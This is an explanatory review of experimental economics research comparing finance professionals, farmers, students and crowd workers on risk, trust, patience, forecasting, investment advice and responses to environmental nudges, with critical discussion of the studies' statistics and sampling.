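In May 2022, Holmén and colleagues asked 205 personnel specialists and middle managers in Swedish finance and insurance to rate each of these explanations from 1 (completely incorrect) to 6 (completely correct). The researchers described each difference in everyday language, without the word "psychopathy".

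On average, the managers rated self-selection highest as an explanation for all four differences. Learned norms came second and selection by the industry third, except for competitiveness, where the ratings were nearly equal. The researchers concluded that the managers considered all three explanations at least somewhat relevant to risk-taking, trustworthiness and competitiveness, but only self-selection relevant to psychopathy.

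This test was lenient. An explanation passed if its average rating was significantly above 3, which meant "somewhat incorrect" and was below the scale's midpoint of 3.5. An explanation with an average of 3.3 could therefore pass even though that rating leans towards disagreement.

The main problem is that managers cannot observe what they were asked to explain, and a stricter threshold would not solve this. They meet people who applied for jobs in finance, but they never see how the same people would have turned out as teachers or engineers. They also have a reason to favour self-selection as an explanation. If untrustworthy people choose finance, neither the managers' hiring nor their firms' culture is to blame. Holmén and colleagues raise this possibility. They also think the three processes may reinforce one another. A reputation for rewarding risk-takers attracts more of them, and they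 may later hire people like themselves.

If finance professionals learned these characteristics at work, one might expect the gap between finance and other industries to grow with age. In the Swedish data, the gap narrowed with age for all four characteristics, although only the change in competitiveness was significant. This is weak evidence, because older professionals joined the industry decades ago, when its culture may have been different, and others of their generation have left.

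Following the same people over time is more informative. In *Attracted to money and risk*, Deter and van Hoorn (2021) analysed more than 2,000 survey responses that 465 German bankers gave between 2000 and 2017. The bankers already had their preferences for risk and money before they started working in finance.

A German study found something similar for trustworthiness. Gill, Heinz, Schumacher and Sutter questioned and tested 265 economics students in Frankfurt in 2013 and later checked where they worked, according to ECONtribute's *financial industry often employs untrustworthy employees*. The least trustworthy were more likely to end up in finance. The published paper, *Social Preferences of Young Professionals and the Financial Industry*, reports that students eager to work in finance had already behaved in a substantially less trustworthy way.

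Both studies are better evidence for selection than the managers' opinions, because the researchers measured the characteristics before the job could have caused them. They do not rule out a further effect of working in finance. If selection is the main cause, researchers could look for lay participants who resemble finance professionals, for example by asking about career interests, but this screening would not be enough if people learn the behaviour at work.

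### Perceptions of risk in nine countries

How much risk people take depends partly on what they consider risky. Finance textbooks usually measure an investment's risk by the standard deviation of its returns, which treats unusually good and bad years alike. One might expect trained professionals to see risk this way more than lay people do.

*What Drives Risk Perception?* (Holzmeister, Huber and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 2,213 finance professionals and 4,559 lay people in nine countries, including China, India, Brazil and the United States. Market research agencies recruited both groups online, so these lay participants were closer to crowd workers than the Swedish ones. Each person saw charts of the yearly returns of nine investments and rated from 1 to 7 how risky each was and how likely they would be to invest in it. The ratings did not affect their pay, and the study did not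 measure forecasting skill because nobody had to predict a price.

All nine investments had an average return of 6% and a standard deviation of either 16% or 32%. Some had symmetric returns and others had skewed returns. A positive skew means that modest losses are common and a few years bring very large gains, and a negative skew means the reverse. The table gives the effect of each feature on perceived risk, in points on the seven-point scale.

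| Feature of the investment | Professionals | Lay people |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of 32% instead of 16% | +0.04 | −0.02 |
| Positive skew instead of symmetry | +0.42 | +0.35 |
| Negative skew instead of symmetry | −0.26 | −0.23 |

Doubling the standard deviation had almost no effect on perceived risk in either group, although both groups were less willing to invest when it was higher. The probability of a loss, by contrast, accounted for 85% of the variation between the nine investments' average risk ratings among professionals and 79% among lay people.

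The samples were large enough to give a fairly precise estimate of the difference between the groups. The effect of the standard deviation on perceived risk differed by 0.06 points, with a 95% interval from about −0.02 to 0.14, so any real difference is probably tiny on a seven-point scale.

Professionals, however, tended to react a little more strongly to the shape of the returns. None of the sixteen differences between the groups' reactions was significant at the threshold Holzmeister and colleagues used, a p-value below 0.005. Three would be significant at the usual 5% level, and in all three the professionals reacted more strongly.

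The study also cannot show whether professionals see less risk in investments overall, because the researchers subtracted each person's average rating from their ratings before the analysis. This removes any difference in average ratings between the groups and leaves only how people distinguish between investments. The result is therefore compatible with the Swedish professionals' greater risk-taking.

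Many of the professionals had jobs that do not involve choosing investments, including about 18% in accounting, controlling or compliance and 13% in administration. Ratings were similar across most types of job, but the 71 fund and portfolio managers differed most from the rest. The resemblance to lay people is therefore least certain for some of the professionals whose investment decisions matter most.

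## Financial forecasting and investment advice by professionals and non-professionals

Most choices in the Swedish study had no right answer, because preferring a safe lottery is not a mistake. A share price forecast, however, can be right or wrong, so people who follow markets for a living ought to have an advantage. Bao, Corgnet and colleagues (2022), in *Financial Forecasting in the Lab and the Field*, note that students have often done at least as well as finance professionals in laboratory experiments. They suspected that the tasks had been too abstract to call for expertise, so they gave analysts and students four tasks, from a simulated coin flip to the real Japanese stock market. They revised the paper in September 2024 and published it in a journal in 2025.

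### Certified analysts and Osaka students

The researchers invited more than 16,000 certified members of the Securities Analysts Association of Japan, whom the paper calls CFAs. Only 255 registered, and 212 completed the first task. They averaged more than ten years of experience, and about 93% were men.

The lay comparison group was 228 students at Osaka University, one of the most selective in Japan, rather than crowd workers. Only about a tenth studied business or economics. The students did as well as the analysts on six puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong. On a test of financial knowledge, the students averaged 8.3 out of 12 and the analysts 10.9.

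The analysts and students all took part online. For each of the first three tasks, analysts received ¥1,000 (about $9.70) and students ¥200, plus a one-in-ten chance of a bonus that depended on their answers. The analysts' payments were always five times the students', which roughly matched the difference in their hourly wages.

Bao and colleagues measured accuracy by the relative error:

error = 100 × |forecast − actual value| / actual value

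If a share ends the month at 100 and the forecast was 108, the error is 8%. The standardised differences in the table come from the 2022 version of the paper, and the other figures come from the revision.

| Task | Average error, analysts | Average error, students | Median error, analysts | Median error, students | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial series | 40.8% | 40.1% | 20% | 40% | 0.03 |
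| Monthly data on unnamed shares | 7,708% | 12,329% | 22.1% | 22.8% | 0.28 (analysts ahead) |
| Daily prices of unnamed shares | 8.2% | 7.7% | 5.7% | 5.6% | 0.16 (students ahead) |
| Nikkei index | 5.0% | 6.6% | 4.7% | 4.6% | 0.24 (analysts ahead) |

### Three tasks without names or news

In the first task, participants saw 16 short charts and learned that each movement was like the flip of a fair coin. For each chart, they owned a bet that paid 100 points if the next movement was up and nothing if it was down, and they named a selling price. A computer then drew a number from 0 to 100. If the number was higher than the price, the participant received that many points instead of the bet. Under this rule, people do best by naming what the bet is worth to them. Someone who asks for 30 may have to give up the bet for 35 points, although it pays 50 on average.

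The correct price was therefore always 50, but both groups missed it by about 20 points on average. The sample was also large enough to show that the two groups were similar. The 90% interval for the standardised difference runs from roughly −0.13 to 0.18, which is within the equivalence margin of 0.2.

The second task used real shares from the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Participants saw twelve months of month-end data without the company's name or the dates, and forecast the next month. Each chart showed either prices or returns (percentage changes in price), and each participant forecast either a price or a return.

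The average errors in this task are probably very large because they involve dividing by returns close to zero. If a share returned 0.01% and the forecast was 5%, the relative error is 49,900%, but the forecast is off by only about five percentage points. Participants' bonuses depended on the error in percentage points. The averages are therefore a poor measure of performance, but the analysts also did better in a test that uses only the ranking of errors (p = 0.013).

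Bao and colleagues attribute the analysts' lead to the versions of the experiment in which participants saw prices and forecast returns, or saw returns and forecast prices, and so had to convert one into the other. The analysts were significantly ahead of the students in those versions and level with them in the others. But the evidence for this explanation is weak. The difference in the analysts' lead between the two kinds of version was not significant at the 5% level (p was about 0.08), and among participants who also took the financial knowledge test, the analysts were significantly ahead in both kinds.

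The third task was more like an analyst's work. Participants saw a year of daily prices, displayed much as they would be on a trading screen, and forecast the price 30 days later. The students were slightly more accurate. In the 2022 version, Bao and colleagues attributed this to the analysts' "zeal", an urge to show expertise through bold forecasts. If a market already reflects all available information, the best forecast is close to the last price. The analysts' forecasts were further from that price than the students' were. In the revised version, Bao and colleagues omit this explanation and say only that the analysts could not use their usual tools and knowledge, which explains why they had no advantage but not why they did worse.

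### Forecasting the Nikkei

The fourth task ran from March to September 2021. Once a month, participants had three or four days to forecast where the Nikkei, Japan's best-known share index, would close three to four weeks later. They could consult any source. The most accurate analyst each month won ¥5,000 and the most accurate student ¥1,000. The analysts made 717 forecasts and the students 538.

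The analysts had a lower average error than the students but a slightly higher median error, so the typical analyst was no more accurate than the typical student. The gap in averages comes from some very bad student forecasts. The standard deviation of the errors was 9.3 percentage points among students and 2.5 among analysts.

A few typing errors could have a large effect. If the groups were equally accurate except that six student forecasts lacked a digit, such as 2,800 for an index at 28,000, those six would account for more than half of the gap in averages and nearly all of the difference in spread. The real outliers may have had other causes, but avoiding an absurd forecast takes less skill than predicting the market.

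In the Swedish-led study *Non-professional versus professional investors' trust in financial analysts' recommendations* (Jansson, Michaelsen and colleagues, 2024), both professional and non-professional investors predicted returns that were too high. The professionals were less confident in their predictions, sold more readily and lost less.

Both groups in Japan would have made much more accurate forecasts by repeating the latest value of the Nikkei, which gave an average error of only 2.1%. The prize may have discouraged this, because more than a hundred analysts competed for a single payment each month, and a bold guess can be worth making when only the closest forecast wins.

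Many professionals also misunderstand why the latest price is such a good forecast. Suppose a company announced weeks ago that its profits would rise. The share price has already gone up, so a buyer today should not expect an unusually high return. In *Mental Models of the Stock Market*, Andre, Schirmer and Wohlfart (2024) asked households, private investors, finance professionals and academics how old news like this would affect future returns. The academics treated the news as irrelevant, but households and professionals often expected old good news to bring higher returns. In a presentation of the results, Andre and colleagues reported that even some professional asset managers overlooked that the price had already adjusted. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the study in 2026 (AlphaGalileo, *Good news, false expectations?*). The study was a survey, but it suggests that working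 in a market does not necessarily teach people how its prices form.

### Realism did not steadily favour the analysts

The economist John List has argued that when researchers generalise from an experiment, the realism of the situation matters more than who takes part. The analysts' advantage over students did not grow steadily as the tasks became more realistic, though it should have if realism alone brought out expertise. The analysts were level with the students in the first task, slightly ahead in the second, slightly behind in the third and slightly ahead in the fourth. A researcher who had run only the third task would have concluded that students forecast better.

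None of these gaps is conclusive on its own. After correction for four comparisons, the p-values for the last three tasks are all about 0.08. People who did well in one task were no more likely to do well in another (the average correlation between tasks was 0.013). With so few forecasts, chance could hide a common skill, but this result gives no reason to think that any one task measures general forecasting ability.

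The third task only looked realistic. An analyst may know how the Nikkei tends to react to inflation or a change in interest rates, but this doesn't help with a share that has no name or date. The analysts could use such knowledge in the fourth task, and 74% of them had forecast the index at least once in the previous year, while the typical student had never done so.

The fourth task also differed from the third in that participants had days instead of minutes, could use professional tools, competed for a prize and repeated the task for up to six months. After each round they saw the actual result next to their own forecast, the average forecast and the three best ones, whereas in the first three tasks they learned nothing about their accuracy until the end. Bao and colleagues changed all of these conditions at once, so their results cannot show which of the differences helped the analysts.

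Adjusting for the use of paid information services reduced the analysts' lead in the Nikkei task by only about 16%, adjusting for effort reduced it by 12%, and adjusting for scores on the financial knowledge test reduced it by 62%. The researchers conclude that knowledge largely explains the lead, but nearly all analysts scored high on that test, so the scores partly just identify who was an analyst. Among the analysts, those with more years of experience were no more accurate. A better test of the role of information would give half of each group the share's name and recent news, and keep everything else the same.

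Bao and colleagues also gave the first three tasks to 149 students at a less selective university. The analysts were clearly more accurate than these students in the first two tasks and about equally accurate in the third. Whether professionals appear to have an advantage on simple tasks therefore depends partly on how well the lay participants reason, and crowd workers could resemble either group of students.

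### Averaging many forecasts

Comparing individuals can also miss an advantage that appears only when forecasts are averaged. In *Do Financial Professionals Process Information Better as a Group Than Non-Professionals?* (2021), 69 finance professionals and 121 private investors who had never worked in finance forecast share prices from the same company information. The professionals' average forecast was significantly more accurate than the private investors' average, although individual professionals were not significantly more accurate than individual private investors.

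Suppose the true price is 5. Two private investors both forecast 7, while two professionals forecast 3 and 7. Everybody is wrong by 2, but the professionals' average is exactly right. In general, the expected squared error of a group's average is

V × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

where V is the average squared error of one person, ρ is the correlation between people's errors and N is the number of people. In a large group this is close to V × ρ. Adding more people hardly helps if they all make the same mistake.

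The private investors' errors were more strongly correlated with one another than the professionals' were. The private investors tended to rely on the same prominent numbers, such as earnings, whereas the professionals varied more in what they considered important. Adding the private investors' forecasts to the professionals' made the average less accurate. A researcher who hopes to replace a few specialists with the average of a thousand crowd workers should therefore check whether the crowd workers' errors cancel out.

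### Recommending investments for strangers

*Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?* (Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues, 2024), published by the Dutch pension research network Netspar, compares how professionals and lay people suit recommendations to particular clients. The experiment ran online in Germany in April and May 2015.

The researchers wrote to 10,000 independent financial advisers and analysed the answers of 421. A market research firm recruited 450 lay advisers and paid them about €6 each, so they resemble crowd workers more than the Osaka students did. But they had to be at least 25, answer three questions about finance correctly and say that they could make basic investment decisions. Only 696 of 6,507 logins led to a completed survey, and the researchers discarded about a third of these surveys for invalid entries. Crowd workers recruited without this screening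 might differ more from professionals.

Each adviser read descriptions of five hypothetical investors, which listed 14 characteristics such as age, income, debts and willingness to take risks. For each investor, the adviser stated how much of a sum set aside for retirement should go into risky assets. Rumpf and colleagues did not tie anyone's pay to the advice because they wanted to know what advisers believed, and real advisers may earn more from some recommendations than from others.

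No single recommendation was correct, but portfolio theory indicates how advice should vary. In its simplest form,

risky share = (expected risky return − safe return) / (risk aversion × variance of the risky return)

If risky assets return 4 percentage points more than safe ones, with a standard deviation of 20% (a variance of 0.04), an investor with a risk aversion of 2 should put 50% into risky assets, and one with a risk aversion of 4 should put in 25%. Under fuller versions of the theory, older people should also take less risk, because they have fewer years of salary ahead to make up for a loss. These versions also imply that, for a given income, the risky share should be smaller when the sum invested is larger, because more of the investor's future spending depends on that sum.

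The table shows how recommendations changed with the investor's characteristics, in percentage points of the sum invested. The figures for doubling are converted from the roughly logarithmic scale in the researchers' model.

| Change in the investor | Professionals | Lay advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 65 or over instead of under 35 | −29.4 | −11.8 |
| One step up a five-step scale of risk tolerance | +5.3 | +3.8 |
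| Over three years' investing experience instead of one to three | +3.3 | −0.3 |
| Double the income | +3.5 | +4.9 |
| Double the sum to invest | −0.1 | −1.6 |

Both groups mostly adjusted their advice in the direction consistent with theory. The professionals reacted more strongly to age, risk tolerance and experience, and only the lay advisers adjusted for the size of the investment. In Rumpf and colleagues' direct tests, all the group differences in the table are significant except the one for income. The stronger reaction is not necessarily better advice, because theory does not establish whether 29 points is a better adjustment for age than 12.

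These differences in how advisers respond to clients matter more than the difference in the average recommendation. After adjustment for the advisers' own characteristics, including their own investments, professionals recommended about 4 percentage points less in risky assets than lay people overall. But for a young low earner with medium risk tolerance, the model predicts a median recommendation of 52% from professionals and 39% from lay people of similar age, income and education. For a wealthy retiree with the same risk tolerance, it predicts 24% from professionals and 36% from lay people aged 50 or over with a similar income and education. If a study used lay people in place of professionals, they would therefore recommend less risk than professionals for the young client and more for the retiree.

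### The adviser's own preferences

Both professional and lay advisers who invested more in risky assets themselves recommended more of them to others, and the strength of this link did not differ detectably between the two groups. On average, the professionals held 53% of their own financial wealth in risky assets, and the lay advisers held 30%.

The researchers also measured advisers' risk tolerance with a game in which players can try for larger winnings at a greater risk of hitting a bomb and losing them. On this measure, professionals' advice reflected their own attitudes more than lay advisers' advice did. A professional who scored 50 points higher on the game's 99-point scale recommended about 5 percentage points more in risky assets, while the difference among lay advisers was about a quarter of a percentage point.

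According to the paper's abstract, professionals also respond more to their own income than lay advisers do. Professionals with higher incomes tended to recommend less risk, while lay advisers with higher incomes tended to recommend slightly more. But neither tendency is statistically significant, and the difference between them has a p-value of 0.066. With so many characteristics in the model, this difference could easily be due to chance.

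In practice, advisers can ask a client further questions, and over the years they may see how the client reacts when the market falls. In the experiment, they had a fixed table of facts and never learned how an investment turned out. Part of an adviser's skill may be discovering that a client who claims to like risk would sell at the first loss, and the professionals could not show that skill using five written descriptions.

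## Farmers and students in agricultural experiments

Agricultural economists often test a policy on students before a government applies it to farmers. Several teams have given both groups the same task to check whether students react as farmers would.

*Comparing Compliance Behaviour of Students and Farmers* (Peth and Mußhoff, 2018) lists eight earlier studies that compared farmers or landowners with students, the smallest of which had 18 farmers and 15 students. Comparisons of farmers with crowd workers are much rarer, and the study of pork professionals and MTurk workers is one of the few. The evidence from agriculture therefore mostly compares farmers with students, many of whom study agriculture and may know more about farming than a typical crowd worker.

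### Keeping fertiliser away from the water

Peth and Mußhoff ran an online game in late 2016 with 163 German farmers and 144 agricultural students. Each player managed a virtual farm of 15 hectares for eight periods, choosing which crops to grow, how much fertiliser to use and how close to the water to spread it. German law required a distance of at least three metres. Players who went closer could earn more and faced no penalty. One participant in ten, drawn at random, received €1 for every €1,000 of profit.

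After the fourth period, some players saw a warning that nitrate from fertiliser harms wildlife and babies, with pictures of a dead fish and a crying baby. Others saw the same warning along with a statement that farmers in their region kept the legal distance. A control group saw no message. Economists call such messages nudges because they try to change behaviour without changing prices or rules.

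The table shows the percentage of decisions that broke the three-metre rule. The last column subtracts the change in the control group, because behaviour may drift during a game even if nobody intervenes.

| Group and message | Before | After | Change | Change relative to control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, no message | 23.0% | 27.6% | +4.6 | |
| Students, warning | 17.6% | 4.8% | −12.8 | −17.4 |
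| Students, warning and neighbours | 24.5% | 14.1% | −10.4 | −15.0 |
| Farmers, no message | 25.4% | 23.7% | −1.7 | |
| Farmers, warning | 17.0% | 9.0% | −8.0 | −6.3 |
| Farmers, warning and neighbours | 16.0% | 8.5% | −7.5 | −5.8 |

Both messages reduced violations among students and farmers. Relative to the control group, the warning had nearly three times as large an effect on students as on farmers. Peth and Mußhoff concluded that students are a good low-cost way to find the direction of a policy's effect, but that researchers should use farmers to estimate its size. They kept this conclusion in the journal version (2019).

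The difference in size is less certain than this ratio suggests. Peth and Mußhoff tested whether the groups broke the rule equally often after the messages, not whether they had changed by different amounts. Their published p-values match a calculation that treats the four decisions a player made in each half of the game as independent. Under that assumption, the difference between the students' 17.4-point change and the farmers' 6.3-point change has a p-value of about 0.14, and the farmers' change is only 1.2 standard errors from zero. If the same people broke the rule in period after period, the changes are estimated more precisely than this, but the published figures don't show by how much.

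On another measure, students and farmers changed in opposite directions. After the warning, the average area that rule-breakers fertilised illegally fell by 3% among students and rose by 3% among farmers. But only about nine student decisions still broke the rule by then, so the students' 3% change is not meaningful evidence against the claim that students get the direction right.

After the message about neighbours, the average area fertilised illegally by rule-breakers rose by 56% among students and 27% among farmers. Peth and Mußhoff call this a boomerang effect and regard it as a sign that students can reproduce even unexpected reactions. A simpler explanation is that people who had illegally fertilised small areas stopped, which raised the average among the remaining rule-breakers. If one farmer illegally fertilises 1,000 square metres and another 3,000, and the first stops, the average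 rises from 2,000 to 3,000, although less fertiliser reaches the water. In the game, the illegally fertilised area per participant fell in both groups, from 336 to 300 square metres among students and from 269 to 181 among farmers.

Telling players about their neighbours did not make the warning more effective in either group. *Advancing Agri-Environmental Policy with Behavioral and Experimental Economics* (Baaken, Thomas and colleagues, 2025), a review of behavioural research on farming, describes a similar result from a game about how long to wait between spraying and harvest. Farmers in that game responded to information, but adding a comparison with other farmers made no difference.

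### Six tasks at three levels of pay

In *How (un)informative are experiments with students for other social groups?*, Grüner, Lehberger and colleagues (2022) looked at general preferences instead of a specific policy. In autumn 2020 they gave 150 German farmers and 150 agricultural students six short tasks online. They randomly assigned each person to low, medium or high pay, with 50 farmers and 50 students at each level. The top lottery prize, for example, was €3.85, €38.50 or €192.50. Only a randomly chosen tenth of participants received their earnings.

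The tasks were:

- **Risk:** the ten pairs of lotteries that the pork professionals also answered.
- **Patience:** twenty choices between a 50% chance of a prize in three weeks and an equal or better chance of the same prize in twelve weeks.
- **Trust:** sending some of 28 tokens to a stranger, in the same kind of trust game as in the Swedish finance study.
- **Altruism:** dividing a sum with a stranger who has no say.
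- **Punishing unfair offers:** stating the smallest share of a sum to accept from a stranger, when a refusal leaves both with nothing.
- **Rewarding generosity:** choosing, as an employee, how much costly effort to make in return for each possible wage.

| Average response | Students at low, medium and high pay | Farmers at low, medium and high pay |
|---|---|---|
| Safer lotteries chosen, out of 10 | 4.84, 5.90, 5.74 | 5.02, 5.90, 5.62 |
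| Earlier prizes chosen, out of 20 | 7.56, 8.14, 4.92 | 11.52, 10.22, 8.98 |
| Tokens sent, out of 28 | 18.6, 18.9, 19.8 | 18.2, 20.3, 21.8 |
| Share given away | 43%, 41%, 44% | 37%, 46%, 40% |
| Smallest share accepted | 34%, 33%, 33% | 37%, 39%, 38% |
| Effort, from 0.1 to 1 | 0.55, 0.54, 0.56 | 0.55, 0.58, 0.64 |

Farmers and students took almost the same amount of risk. When pay rose from low to medium, both groups became more cautious by about one lottery choice, but a further rise to high pay made neither group more cautious. Earlier, Herberich and List had found American farmers slightly more risk averse than economics students, while Maart-Noelck and Mußhoff had found German farmers less risk averse than students, most of whom studied agriculture.

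The match between students and farmers may also depend on the gender makeup of the two groups. About 74% of the students were women, while 84% of the farmers were men. Women tend to be more risk averse in such tasks, so Grüner and colleagues suspect that something else offset the effect of gender. Male students might have taken more risk than the farmers did.

Farmers and students differed most in patience. Farmers chose the earlier prize more often at every level of pay, by about half a standard deviation overall. Judging by their answers at low pay, the average student would need interest of about 13% a year to wait, and the average farmer about 22%. A study of students could therefore overestimate how willing farmers are to make investments that pay off slowly.

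Grüner and colleagues also concluded that high pay increased patience more among students than among farmers. The effect of pay was significant among students (p = 0.04) but not among farmers (p = 0.18). Yet between low and high pay, the average number of earlier prizes chosen fell by similar amounts, 2.64 among students and 2.54 among farmers. The groups differed at medium pay, but these averages give little reason to think that students responded more strongly overall.

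In the trust task, farmers seemed to respond to pay more than students did. Farmers sent 3.6 more tokens at high pay than at low pay and students sent 1.2 more, but the difference between these effects is only about one standard error. Farmers also rewarded generous wages with more effort when the stakes were high, while students' effort hardly changed. This difference is more suggestive (p of about 0.09), but it is one of several that could have stood out by chance.

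Farmers were somewhat less willing than students to accept unfair offers, demanding about five percentage points more of the sum (p ≈ 0.006 with the three pay levels combined). Pay had no detectable effect on either group. In the altruism task, students gave more at low and high pay and farmers gave more at medium pay, but none of these differences was significant. This result does not support the common finding that students are less generous than other people.

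Grüner said in a university press release that the study "could call into question a lot of the results of previous studies" (Leonhardt, 2022, *Behavioural research*). That is a strong conclusion to draw from these data, because only three of the 18 comparisons between farmers and students (one for each task and pay level) had a p-value below 0.05. But with 50 people in each group, the other 15 could easily have missed real differences. Grüner and colleagues also warn that the p-values are hard to interpret because neither group was a random sample.

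Crowd workers might resemble farmers more than students do in some of these tasks. *Testing the Waters*, by Snowberg and Yariv, gave an incentivised survey to nearly all the students at one American university, a representative sample of Americans, and MTurk workers. According to Grüner and colleagues' summary, the students were the least impatient, least risk averse and least generous, though they also received almost three times as much pay. If both farmers and crowd workers are less patient than students, the gap between farmers and students is a poor guide to the gap between farmers and crowd workers, which only a direct comparison could measure.

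### Changing the people and the wording

Students and farmers could behave differently because farmers recognise the situation in the task and students do not. Ferré, Engel and Gsottbauer (2023) examined this in *External validity of economic experiments on Agri-environmental scheme design*. They varied the type of participant and the wording of the task to see whether either would change the direction or size of a policy's effect.

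The policy was an agglomeration payment, which farmers receive only if they achieve a result together. An earlier paper by the same team, *Which Agglomeration Payment for a Sustainable Management of Organic Soils in Switzerland?* (2018), explains why a government might want one. Drained organic soils release large amounts of greenhouse gases, and farmers have to cooperate to rewet them because neighbouring areas of this soil depend on each other. A farmer who expects the neighbours to refuse has little reason to join, so the policy's effect depends on what farmers expect of each other as well as on the sum offered.

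The type of participant significantly changed the size of the policy's effect, while the wording had no significant effect on behaviour. Ferré and colleagues attribute the difference between the groups to their personal characteristics and preferences. If so, describing the task in agricultural terms would not be enough to make the effect the same size in students as in professionals. According to Peth and Mußhoff, however, a 2017 version of the study found that the policy options ranked in the same order in both groups.

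Sometimes the effects are the same size in both groups. In *Subsidy Incidence in Agricultural Land Markets* (2011), students and agricultural professionals negotiated farm rents in separate sessions, with a subsidy for the tenant. Landlords captured 21.5% of the subsidy through higher rents in both groups. A bargaining experiment by Waichman and Ness, one of the eight comparisons that Peth and Mußhoff list, also found similar prices and quantities among farmers and students, though the farmers left more of the gains to the buyers. Bargaining may leave less room for personal preferences, since a landlord who asks too much finds no tenant, but two experiments are too few to establish this.

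### How often the direction agrees

Baaken and colleagues conclude that agricultural students can sometimes stand in for farmers to show the direction of a policy's effect, but that the size of the effect can differ substantially between the two groups. The fertiliser game fits this pattern, as do most of Grüner and colleagues' results on pay. Farmers' and students' results changed in the same direction between low and high pay in five of the six tasks. The exception was the smallest share accepted, which fell by less than one percentage point among students and rose by less than one among farmers.

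However, two groups that respond at random will move in the same direction about half the time. The probability of at least five agreements in six is then 7/64, or about 11%, so this count alone is weak evidence. Agreement is better evidence when both groups respond strongly, as they did when higher pay made them more cautious with lotteries. When the true effect in either group is close to zero, the observed direction is largely due to chance.

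Treatment effects can also differ in direction between the two groups when they are not obviously small. In the farm disease game, hiding the neighbours' protection led MTurk workers to protect more and pork professionals to protect slightly less, although this contrast has not been properly tested. People can react to a warning about dead fish without knowing anything about farming, but their reaction to what the neighbours do may depend on having had neighbours with pigs. The rule that easy samples get the direction right is therefore safer for treatments like the warning than for treatments that involve neighbours' behaviour.

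Most of these studies were also too small to compare effects precisely, which takes several times as many people as measuring one effect. Rellensmann and Thomas (2025) noted in *Comparing the internal and external validity of economic experiments* that no experiment in agricultural economics had systematically measured how much the choice of participants and setting matters. In June 2025 they were collecting data from farmers online, agricultural students online and in classrooms, and other students online and in a laboratory. This design could help separate the effect of the participants from the effect of the setting.

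### Choosing a policy and working out its cost

In the fertiliser game, the warning alone reduced violations slightly more than the longer message did in both groups, by 17.4 points against 15.0 among students and by 6.3 against 5.8 among farmers. If both messages cost the same and a government could afford only one, these estimates, taken at face value, would favour the warning whichever group's results it used. The student results would still greatly overstate how much either message reduces violations among farmers.

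A government that used the same figures to estimate the warning's cost-effectiveness would get a misleading answer. For example, farmers in a region might make 10,000 decisions a year about fertilising beside water, and a campaign might cost €200,000.

| Results used | Reduction in violations | Violations prevented | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 17.4 points | 1,740 | €115 |
| Farmers | 6.3 points | 630 | €317 |

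Both groups' results indicate that the campaign works, but whether it is worth paying for can depend on which group's results are used. If inspectors could prevent violations for €200 each, the campaign would be cheaper based on the students' results, but the inspectors would be cheaper based on the farmers' results.

Choosing between two policies can go wrong too. Let the effect on farmers be k times the effect on students:

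effect on farmers = k × effect on students

If k is positive, a policy's effect has the same direction in students and farmers. Students' results are guaranteed to rank two policies correctly only if k is also the same for both. In the fertiliser game, k was about 0.36 for the warning and 0.39 for the longer message, close enough that the two ranked in the same order in both groups. But suppose a fine would reduce violations by 10 points in both groups, which makes its k equal to 1. The warning would then reduce violations more than the fine among students (17.4 points against 10), but less among farmers (6.3 against 10).

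Students are therefore most useful for comparing variants of the same policy, such as two wordings of a letter, where k is likely to be similar. Using them to compare a letter with a fine or a subsidy is riskier. A researcher could test both policies on a small group of farmers to estimate k for each, then use students to compare variants of each policy, but estimates from only a few dozen farmers would be very rough.

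### Farmers who decline to take part

Using farmers solves the problem only if those who take part resemble those who do not. Grüner and colleagues first asked commercial survey panels for farmers who matched the national population in age, gender, region and income. This was not feasible, so they recruited through farmers' associations, an agricultural initiative and farms that train apprentices. In the United States, Weigel and colleagues invited several thousand farmers online, and none took part.

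Some farmers are busy, but others object to the methods. In early 2022, researchers emailed a survey about economic experiments to 8,944 randomly selected Swedish farmers, and 406 (4.5%) completed it. Each farmer read about an imaginary trial of a scheme that pays for environmentally friendly farming. In one version, chance decided who could join the scheme, and 24% found this acceptable. In the other, everyone could join but chance decided who received a higher payment, and only 7% found it acceptable. The researchers had expected the opposite, since the second version excludes nobody. The farmers' answers differed little whether they imagined themselves among the winners or the losers.

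The survey also described a game in which players decide how much money to put into a shared pot. Farmers rated how various features would affect their willingness to play, from 1 (much less likely) to 7 (much more likely).

| Feature of the experiment | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Every participant receives a summary of the results | 4.8 |
| Farmers helped to design the study | 4.6 |
| Everyone receives a small payment | 4.4 |
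| Pay depends on the participant's own decisions | 3.1 |
| Policymakers use the results | 3.1 |
| Pay also depends on other participants' decisions | 3.0 |
| Researchers give false information about other players | 2.4 |
| Only a few people, chosen at random, receive a larger payment | 2.2 |

More than half of the farmers said that pay based on their own decisions would make them less likely to take part. The feature they disliked most, even more than being lied to, was paying only a few randomly chosen participants, which both German studies did.

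Farmers may still take part in studies with features they say they dislike. The Swedish researchers promised half of the people they invited 60 kronor (about €5) and the other half a one-in-ten chance of 600 kronor. The two groups completed almost the same number of surveys, 202 and 205. These were small sums for answering questions, so the result doesn't show how farmers would react to an experiment that paid them according to their choices.

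The type of offer may still have affected who took part. Farmers who were offered a lottery rated random payment slightly higher than the others did, at 2.4 compared with 2.0. Perhaps the lottery attracted people who mind chance less, or the offer made random payment seem more normal. Acceptance may be even lower among Swedish farmers in general than in this survey, because those most hostile to research probably ignored the email.

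A low response rate doesn't bias an experiment by itself. Bias arises when the reasons for refusing are related to the behaviour that the experiment measures. Suppose half of all farmers trust the authorities and would respond to a warning by cutting their violations by 12 percentage points. The other half distrust the authorities and would ignore it. The true average effect is 6 points. If 10% of the trusting farmers agree to take part and only 2% of the distrustful ones do, an invitation to 1,000 farmers brings in 50 of the first kind and 10 of the second. The experiment will then find an average effect of

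(50 × 12 + 10 × 0)/60 = 10 points

Inviting 10,000 farmers would bring in 600 participants and give the same wrong answer more precisely. In general, the error is

bias = covariance between the chance of taking part and the size of the effect / average chance of taking part

In this example the covariance is 0.24 and the average chance of taking part is 0.06, which gives an error of 4 points. This bias could make farmers look more like students than they are, if students respond strongly to warnings and only the more responsive farmers take part. It could also make farmers look less like students than they are, if those who volunteer already follow the rules, because a warning would then change their behaviour little.

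Baaken and colleagues report that some farmers who have agreed to take part later drop out because they disagree with how an experiment describes farming, and that others refuse the payment. Farmers who refuse it stay in the data, but their choices are then hypothetical, while the students still play for money.

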